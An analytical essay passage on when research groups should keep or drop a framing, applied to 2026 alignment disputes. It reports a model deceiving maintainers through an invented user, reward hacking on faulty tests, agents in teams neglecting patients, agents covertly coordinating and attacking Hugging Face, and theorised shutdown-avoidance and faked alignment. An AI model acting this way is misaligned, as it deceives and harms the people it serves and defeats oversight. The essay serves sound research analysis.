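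Nobody knows the real error rates of such reviews, so a group shouldn't take the 25 percent as a rule. The calculation is more useful for deciding how to improve a review. Cutting false alarms from 10 to 5 percent adds 0.35 person-years, while raising the share of wrong framings caught from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.3. So it's worth having reviewers who take care not to condemn sound work, even if they miss a few more wrong framings.

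### Continue, change the method, split or reframe

A review should end in a decision. Suppose the office group then tests perfectly clear instructions, with and without rewards for finishing by any means.

| What the group finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Clear instructions greatly reduce forbidden actions, and its own method is starting to have the same effect on vague ones. | Continue |
| Clear instructions greatly reduce forbidden actions, but its own method has no effect on them. | Change the method |
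| Clear instructions help only when training does not reward finishing at any cost. | Split the group between the two causes |
| Clear instructions help in neither case, and changing the rewards does. | Reframe |

Splitting the group also makes sense when two framings are about equally likely and the experiment that would distinguish them takes years. Both halves must be large enough to make progress. A group of five can usually divide into three and two, unless it needs all five people to run its equipment. Splitting can also be a way to avoid an argument, so the group should decide at the start which result would bring the two halves back together.

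A group that changes its problem should put the new one through the same review. The new framing may look better only because nobody has looked for its faults yet, whereas the old one's faults are well known after five years. The group may also be able to keep some of its old work. For example, a model that interprets instructions well could help the office group separate incidents where the agent misunderstood from those where it disobeyed.

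### Why a field may keep an unlikely framing

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out that what is best for a field can differ from what looks best to each scientist in it. If everyone works on the approach most likely to be right, the last few people to join add almost nothing, and nobody works on less likely approaches.

Suppose ten research groups share a goal, and exactly one of two framings is right. Framing A has an 80 percent chance of being the right one and framing B has 20 percent. A group that works on the right framing has a 50 percent chance of reaching the goal, independently of the others. If $n$ groups work on A, the chance that at least one group succeeds is

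$$0.8\,(1 - 0.5^{n}) + 0.2\,(1 - 0.5^{10-n}).$$

This comes to 80 percent with all ten groups on A and 98 percent with the best division, six on A and four on B. So the field should put four groups on B, even though B is probably wrong and any of those groups would choose A if it considered only which framing was more likely to be right.

Kitcher argued that ambition can help here, because scientists who want credit have a reason to avoid work that many others are already doing. In 2003 Michael Strevens developed this idea by examining the priority rule, under which the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit. In the example, if all ten groups work on A, each has about an 8 percent chance of being first. A group that moves to B has a 10 percent chance, so one group will move. A second group would not follow, because its chance would be only 7.5 percent on B and about 9 percent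 if it stayed. The field ends up with nine groups on A and one on B, and its chance of success is 90 percent. Competition for credit helps, but a funder who paid three more groups to work on B could do better.

The example assumes that groups get credit only for reaching the goal. In practice, people also get credit for solving the problem they set themselves, so the priority rule can encourage streetlighting. Even a field with many competing groups can have nobody working on an important framing.

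A group should therefore find out who else is working on its problem before it acts on a review. If twenty other groups share its framing, the field loses little if the group drops the agenda by mistake. If no other group does, the field may lose far more than the group's own 10 person-years. Suppose it would lose 30. After a bad verdict, the framing has a 68 percent chance of being wrong, so dropping the agenda saves 6.8 person-years on average but loses 9.5. The only group working on a framing should wait for stronger evidence than a group with many competitors needs. A field can still abandon a framing once the chance that it is right is too small to justify even one group.

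### When time is short

Researchers who expect powerful AI within a few years may object that their field has too little time for such variety. The example partly supports them. If a deadline leaves each group on the right framing with only a 5 percent chance of success, even the tenth group on A is worth more than the first group on B, so everyone should work on A. The last column of the table gives equal weight to a long and a short deadline.

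| Groups on A | Groups on B | Chance of success, long deadline | Chance of success, short deadline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 31% | 60% |
| 7 | 3 | 97% | 27% | 62% |
| 6 | 4 | 98% | 25% | 61% |

If people are sure that the deadline is short, they should concentrate on the most likely framing, but if they think a long deadline is as likely as a short one, they should still assign about three groups to B. The objection therefore depends on how confident they are about the deadline, and on everyone agreeing that A is four times as likely as B. If the two framings were equally likely, a short deadline would be no reason to abandon either.

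A short deadline also leaves less time to recover from working on the wrong problem, but it makes a long review harder to justify. A group with two person-years left would lose about 0.3 person-years by holding the review described above. It could still spend an afternoon imagining that its research succeeds but the goal isn't met, and ask one outsider to read its incident logs.

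## Applying the tests to the present dispute in alignment research

In late 2026, alignment researchers disagree about whether most of their field is working on the right problem. Some think that experiments on current models miss the hard part, which will appear only when AI is much more capable. Others think the experiments are bringing the field close to a solution. Still others think it is a mistake to study one model at a time, because the danger comes from many AI systems and institutions interacting. Some critics think the main obstacles are social. No single comparison will settle this, but each position has premises that people can write down, and most imply something that could be observed within a few years.

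### Whether the work misses the hard part

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work far outside the situations it was trained in, well enough for it to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. He also predicted that its good behavior will not carry over in the same way. He called this moment the "sharp left turn".

Soares's main comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that spread their genes, and it gave them hunger and a sex drive to that effect. When their descendants became clever enough to understand genes, they invented condoms instead of starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes. He thinks AI will likewise become more capable without adopting its developers' goals. Accurate thinking works much the same way whatever one is trying to do, so many kinds of training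 teach it, but nothing comparable leads an AI to its developers' goals. An AI with almost any goal can also work out that it will fail if someone shuts it down, which gives it a reason to override whatever training taught it to accept shutdown.

Soares imagines a company that trains its AI to let certain characters remove it from video games and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Its results are real, but they all come from before the sharp left turn.

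The evidence for this is thin, because human evolution is a single case and natural selection could not foresee problems or adjust its methods as developers can. Soares accepts that developers have this advantage but doesn't think current proposals use it enough. His argument is also hard to test, since he predicts that AI will behave well until it is too late. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the argument a 50 percent chance of being right, and that the probability of current models behaving as well as they do is 80 percent if it is right and 95 percent if it is wrong. Observing their good behavior would then lower the 50 percent only to about 46.

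Soares admitted that this property is inconvenient. He listed in advance some evidence that would not impress him, such as good answers to moral questions, and some evidence that might, such as AI passing certain levels of capability without a sharp turn. But he didn't say which levels, and hoped to recognize them when he saw them. A group reviewing its own agenda should specify such levels in advance.

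*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) offers a version that is easier to test. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work. He considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", but thinks alignment has been tested only on the easy cases. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was wrong. The misaligned models found so far have mostly revealed their misalignment, for instance by stating bad intentions in their reasoning. Both may stop being true once models are smarter than the people checking them.

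At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance that each of three causes of misalignment would be catastrophic. He revisited them almost two years later.

| Cause | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text makes a model misaligned by itself | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a bad character that the model learned from text | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
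| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world creates an agent with its own long-term goals | 20–25% | Hardly tested yet |

The last cause worries him most. Training an AI to run a company, for example, rewards it for gathering money and influence. Once it has long-term goals, it has a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes those goals, and then training can no longer correct it.

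Hubinger lowered one of his estimates because a prediction had come true, which most people in this dispute have not done publicly. Evidence could also reduce his biggest worry. He wants researchers to investigate long tasks using "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw so that people can study it. If researchers trained models to run simulated businesses for months and kept finding no hidden pursuit of power, that would be evidence against his worry. His account of what developers had not yet done is a year old and may no longer be accurate.

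### How hard and how wrong

Hubinger places his view on a scale of difficulty drawn by Chris Olah, also of Anthropic. The scale runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo program and the P versus NP problem in theoretical computer science to "impossible". Hubinger says alignment is at most as hard as the steam engine if developers only have to train away misbehavior they can easily detect. He thinks alignment could still be as hard as Apollo.

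The scale combines how much work a problem takes with whether it needs a new idea. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) uses AI chatbots to estimate the work that went into each example. Making steam engines safe took about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. People had spent only about 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP, but it is farther along the scale because it seems to need a new idea, which money and staff can't reliably produce.

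So a researcher who compares alignment to Apollo is saying that the field has roughly the right problem but far too few people, while one who compares it to P versus NP may be saying that most of the field is working on the wrong problem. The essay favors a difficulty between the steam engine and Apollo, and guesses that alignment is 10 to 20 percent done after 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. Those figures are very rough, and counting years of work can't show whether the work was on the right problem.

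### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody, including the president of the United States, could stop them. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

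*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton called training on people's ratings a temporary fix, because it rewards AI for getting a high score rather than for helping people. Christiano described how a Claude model posted malicious code during a safety evaluation. When a human maintainer got in the way, the model invented another user to argue that the code was reasonable. This shows that a model may deceive people to finish a task, but people found out, so the incident belongs with the detectable misbehavior that Hubinger expects developers to handle.

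An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI bears more directly on the concern about scores. A model that pursues its developers' goals usually behaves the same way as one that acts to satisfy its grader, the program that scores its work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing a model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

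| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that had only picked up a bad habit should not change its behavior this much when its beliefs about the grader change. The method therefore helps distinguish gaming a task from pursuing reward, which Turner said nobody could do reliably. But these versions of o3 had not gone through safety training, so the numbers don't describe the models people use. The experiment also gives some support to optimists, because it detected a motive that ordinary tests would have missed.

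Soares, Hubinger and Christiano all expect trouble, but only Soares accuses most of the field of solving the wrong problem. He wrote that nearly all current approaches assume the hard part away or address something else, much like Wentworth's complaint about streetlighting. Hubinger wants more of several existing kinds of research, including interpretability. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. Introducing an interview with him, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. That describes unfinished methods and a short deadline, which call for different remedies than a wrong problem does.

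### Evidence that the problem is tractable

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, gives the most detailed case for optimism in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argues that people only have to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They can check its work because alignment research is their own field. And since AI improves in many small steps, developers can, in his view, keep adjusting their methods.

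Leike's best evidence comes from 2025. Early that year, models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were lying and cheating, and he was worried enough to write his colleagues a memo, which he says has not held up. Anthropic's researchers then measured its models with automated audits. One AI tries to get a model to misbehave, for example by telling it that it is about to be shut down, and another AI judges what the model does. The models released in September and November did much better than those released in May. Fairly simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one kind of misbehavior, in which an agent acts against the people it works for.

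He had worried that more reinforcement learning would make models impossible to align, and it didn't. This is evidence against that worry, but it is weaker evidence about models that people can't check.

The audits also helped Anthropic decide what to change, so they can't serve as the independent second measure that an agenda needs. Low scores are harder to interpret when a model recognizes tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Leike answers this second objection well for the next model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made the model more likely to recognize tests. The finished model recognized tests less often and misbehaved less. If recognition explained the improvement, one would expect it to have misbehaved more.

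Leike acknowledges that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what models produce. For much of 2025 his team tried to improve supervision of "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult and have no clear measure of success. The team made little progress and doesn't know why.

This could become a serious problem for Leike's plan, since choosing the right research problem is a hard fuzzy task. He thinks researchers can work around it by measuring progress where they can, letting AI try many ideas, and having it repeat the most interesting experiments. A commenter on his post objected that AI systems with similar training would make similar mistakes, so repeating an experiment would not expose those mistakes. The commenter added that small judgments run through all research, including which results to plot and which patterns to mention. If that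 is right, people can't limit their checking to the fuzzy parts.

Other researchers have become even more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The next month David Dalrymple, who directs a research program at a British government agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Such changes show that people who know the field found the evidence persuasive, but are not themselves additional evidence.

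Garriga-Alonso's argument depends on a premise that people can check. He thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because progress is smooth and no new model will be far enough ahead to seize a decisive advantage. Christiano disagrees, and thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If Christiano is right about the speed, learning from failures may be too slow, even if the method is otherwise sound.

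### Replies to the sharp left turn

*How hard a problem is alignment?* disputes the idea that people can control a mind only with methods too clever for that mind to understand. Its author says he understands perfectly well that evolution gave him brain chemicals that make him love his wife and child. He thinks he could have rebelled, but he didn't want to.

This is a good objection to the claim that understanding a motive destroys it. But the author also says that he is only weakly attached to spreading his genes and has never got around to becoming a sperm donor. Soares would say this was his point, that evolution gave people lasting motives but not the one it was selecting for. The important question is whether developers can choose an AI's motives much more precisely than evolution could choose ours.

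*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the argument, presents the opposite case, that alignment carries over to new situations better than capabilities do. It traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about whether an AI acts on its own or under close supervision. Researchers could therefore train several models of increasing ability under supervision, then let them work alone for increasingly long periods and measure separately how well their skill and their good behavior hold up. If behavior held up at least as well as skill at every level of ability, Soares's argument would be somewhat weaker, even before anyone built a superintelligence.

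Hubinger and Leike, who are colleagues, agree about most of this. Both think that current models are fairly well aligned, that superhuman models will be harder to align, and that AI should do much of the remaining research. Hubinger adds that people must keep working on the hard parts themselves, because otherwise they won't know what to ask the AI for. The two differ mainly in how worried they are, and a review of either agenda would find nearly the same framing.

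### Groups of agents

A critic can accept everything Leike says about single models and still think they are the wrong unit to study. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, these institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to change them. This could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked. Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) doubt that people would ever agree on one set of values for AI. They want developers to plan for lasting disagreement by allowing norms to differ from place to place and supporting institutions that settle conflicts.

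If these critics are right, research on single models makes the level-of-analysis error, like studying individual households when a town has too few homes. Two experiments from November 2026 test a small part of this idea.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude model working alone with a team of nine copies of it, a manager and eight programmers. In one task, both had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

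No program could do both. Treating $n$ of the 100 test patients costs an average of

$$\frac{4000\,n + 500\,(100 - n)}{100} = 500 + 35\,n$$

dollars per patient, so the budget allowed for 14 patients, and 28 had sepsis. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and teams sacrificed more patients. With the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases on average than the single agent's did. For Claude Opus 4.7 the gap was 36 points, and for Sonnet 4.6 only about one.

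The order changed on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So nobody could have predicted how a team would behave from how its model behaved alone, or even from how the team did on the other task.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer finished its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it harmed patients, or try to fix it. On average across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. When the researchers compared runs that were alike in these three behaviors, the difference fell to 4 points. The behaviors weren't assigned at random, so this analysis can't prove the cause, and it explained the news results less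 well. But in the sepsis task, making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and having the manager write down the safety requirements brought teams to about the level of single agents. Reviews and a group chat did not do so reliably.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on whether agents learn to cheat from one another. The agents got programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. They could report the fault, hand in correct code that failed, or cheat by writing code that produced the answer the test required, which they had been told not to do. In one experiment with an OpenAI model, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work.

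Rejecting cheats did not fully prevent other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who saw them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents lowered the share who cheated after three rounds from 30 to 12 percent.

Part of the apparent group effect in these experiments came from the teams' instructions. Agents in teams cheated 33 percent of the time in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work, compared with 7 percent for agents working alone. Vaid traced this difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the tests would be accepted. Single agents given the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

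The most important exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. This is good evidence for fixing individual models first, because better training might make a model immune to bad examples. But such immunity would not obviously help with the failure that Srinivasan and colleagues found in earlier Claude models, where the agents broke no rule but did the work they were given and left the patients to someone else.

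In real deployments, agents may also serve different people. *Worse Together* (2026) describes 77 scenarios in which several users' agents needed the same limited resource. The group as a whole did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

An incident in July 2026 showed that large numbers of agents can also organize themselves. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board during a test in which OpenAI had meant to keep them separate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so the incident supports both Christiano's worry about scores and the worry about groups.

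All this makes a strong case for testing teams as well as single models, but it is only weak evidence for gradual disempowerment. These agents worked together on short tasks, while gradual disempowerment concerns whole societies over years. The best reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that trustworthy AI could warn people that they were losing influence and help them design better institutions. They can answer that people may be unable to act on the warning if companies and governments profit from ignoring it. We can't tell which view is right from an experiment with nine programmers.

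### Institutions and the people in charge

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will probably keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They call for institutional reform and describe society's ability to withstand harm as the most neglected defense against AI risks.

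Under this framing, society will have time to adapt. But Christiano told Patel that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If that happens, even well-chosen reforms will arrive too late if they take ten years.

Many people who take the technical danger seriously also think the bottleneck is social. Stuart Russell, an AI professor quoted in Transformer, believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, has written that political will and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* replies to Hubinger that even if alignment were that easy, people would probably still die unless governments and developers took extinction more seriously.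 Christiano wants developers to stop training larger models until they have built the means to slow down safely later.

These people mean different things. Kapoor and colleagues think society can limit the harm even if technical alignment remains imperfect. Russell and Greenblatt think technical work can succeed if governments make companies do enough of it. In their view, alignment research is working on the right problem, but someone else must also solve a political one.

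A more radical criticism is that nobody could ever "solve" alignment. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares it to bringing up children, staying married and keeping the peace between countries, where people keep adjusting as everyone involved changes rather than solving the problem once. The essay also raises the question of whom AI should be aligned to, since users, shareholders, voters and developers want different things.

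The essay is right that no single paper will finish the work. But work that needs constant upkeep can still include problems that can be solved. A bridge always needs inspection, but engineers still had to learn how to keep it standing. Parents also usually get another chance after a mistake, which people might not get after an AI takeover.

One reader answered the question of whom to align AI to by pointing out that most societies already let adults do what they like as long as they don't seriously harm others. AI companies' usage policies contain much the same rule. It works well for obvious cases but helps less when a company's AI lawfully puts thousands of people out of work, or when two users' agents try to book the same appointment.

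### Where people disagree about goals

Whom AI should serve is a question about goals, so more experiments will not settle it. Someone who wants AI to follow its owner's instructions is not making a Type III error merely because someone else wants AI to follow the will of the majority.

Soares largely avoids this dispute by setting a very modest goal. He thinks aiming a powerful AI at anything is much harder than deciding where to aim it, and he would call such an AI safe if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing a billion people. He wants people to give the first powerful systems limited tasks that end the immediate danger, and to leave larger questions about values for later. Leibo and colleagues can reasonably object that whoever chooses those tasks will already have made decisions for everyone else. That objection is about who has the right to choose, so it doesn't show that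 Soares has misunderstood the technical problem.

Christiano, who fears a takeover, has a goal close to that of Kulveit and colleagues, although theirs seems different at first. They would count it as a failure if AI kept everyone comfortable but powerless, and he said that a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died. He and Kulveit's group therefore disagree mainly about how people are likely to lose control, and evidence can bear on that.

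The sepsis experiment also involves a value judgment. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's behavior as the standard, so a team looks worse if it saves money at the expense of patients. Most people would accept that judgment when a missed case is fatal, but a hospital that really had only $1,000 per patient might not be able to. Whichever choice one prefers, the experiment shows that putting agents in a team changed the choice they made.

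### What each position predicts

For each position, the table gives one or two predictions that the other positions don't share, or share only in part. Some of these go beyond what proponents have written.

| Position | What it predicts for the next few years | Whether anyone is measuring it |
|---|---|---|
| The work misses the hard part | As models train on longer tasks and become more capable, safeguards that worked on weaker models will fail abruptly while their skills carry over. | In part. Højmark and colleagues followed one motive through the training of one model. Model organisms could test training on long tasks. |
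| The problem is tractable | Each generation will behave better on checks that nobody used to improve it, and AI will begin to make progress on hard fuzzy tasks. | In part. Anthropic audits its models but also uses the audits to improve them. Leike reported little progress on fuzzy tasks. |
| The unit is wrong | Teams will keep behaving worse than single models, even as single models improve. People will lose influence over institutions although no AI disobeys its owner. | Teams, yes, in short laboratory tasks. The experiments on teams say nothing about influence over institutions. |
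| The bottleneck is social | Organizations that use the same models will suffer very different amounts of harm, depending on their rules and preparation. AI's effects will lag years behind its abilities. | Apparently not the first. It would need records of incidents from many organizations, along with which models they used. People track abilities and effects, but mostly separately. |

The predictions are compatible, since single models might improve, as Leike expects, while teams of them continue to neglect their patients. A funder can therefore pay for the measurements without first choosing between the predictions.

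The prediction about long tasks would be the most valuable to test early, since Hubinger considers training on them the most dangerous cause and thinks researchers can probably study it already. The test would be most useful if each side wrote down in advance how much power seeking it expected to find. If Leike and Hubinger gave the same number, that would show that they disagree about something else.

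Christiano's forecast has an early date but will teach people less than it seems to. He gives superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving within a year at the current pace, so he expects a year without it two times out of three. Suppose someone is evenly divided between his estimate and the view that it certainly won't arrive that soon. After a year in which developers kept going at full speed and no superintelligence appeared, the probability that Christiano's estimate was right would be

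$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.5}{\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = 0.4.$$

Anyone who then said he had been refuted would be wrong. If developers slowed down, as he wants them to, people would learn even less from the year.

Combining existing methods would take less work. Anthropic could run its automated audits on teams of agents as well as on single models, and publish both results for each new release. If the gap between the two results closed as single models improved, Leike's approach would be enough for this kind of failure. If the gap persisted through several releases, researchers would have good reason to make the team their unit of study, long before anyone could measure AI's effects on human institutions.
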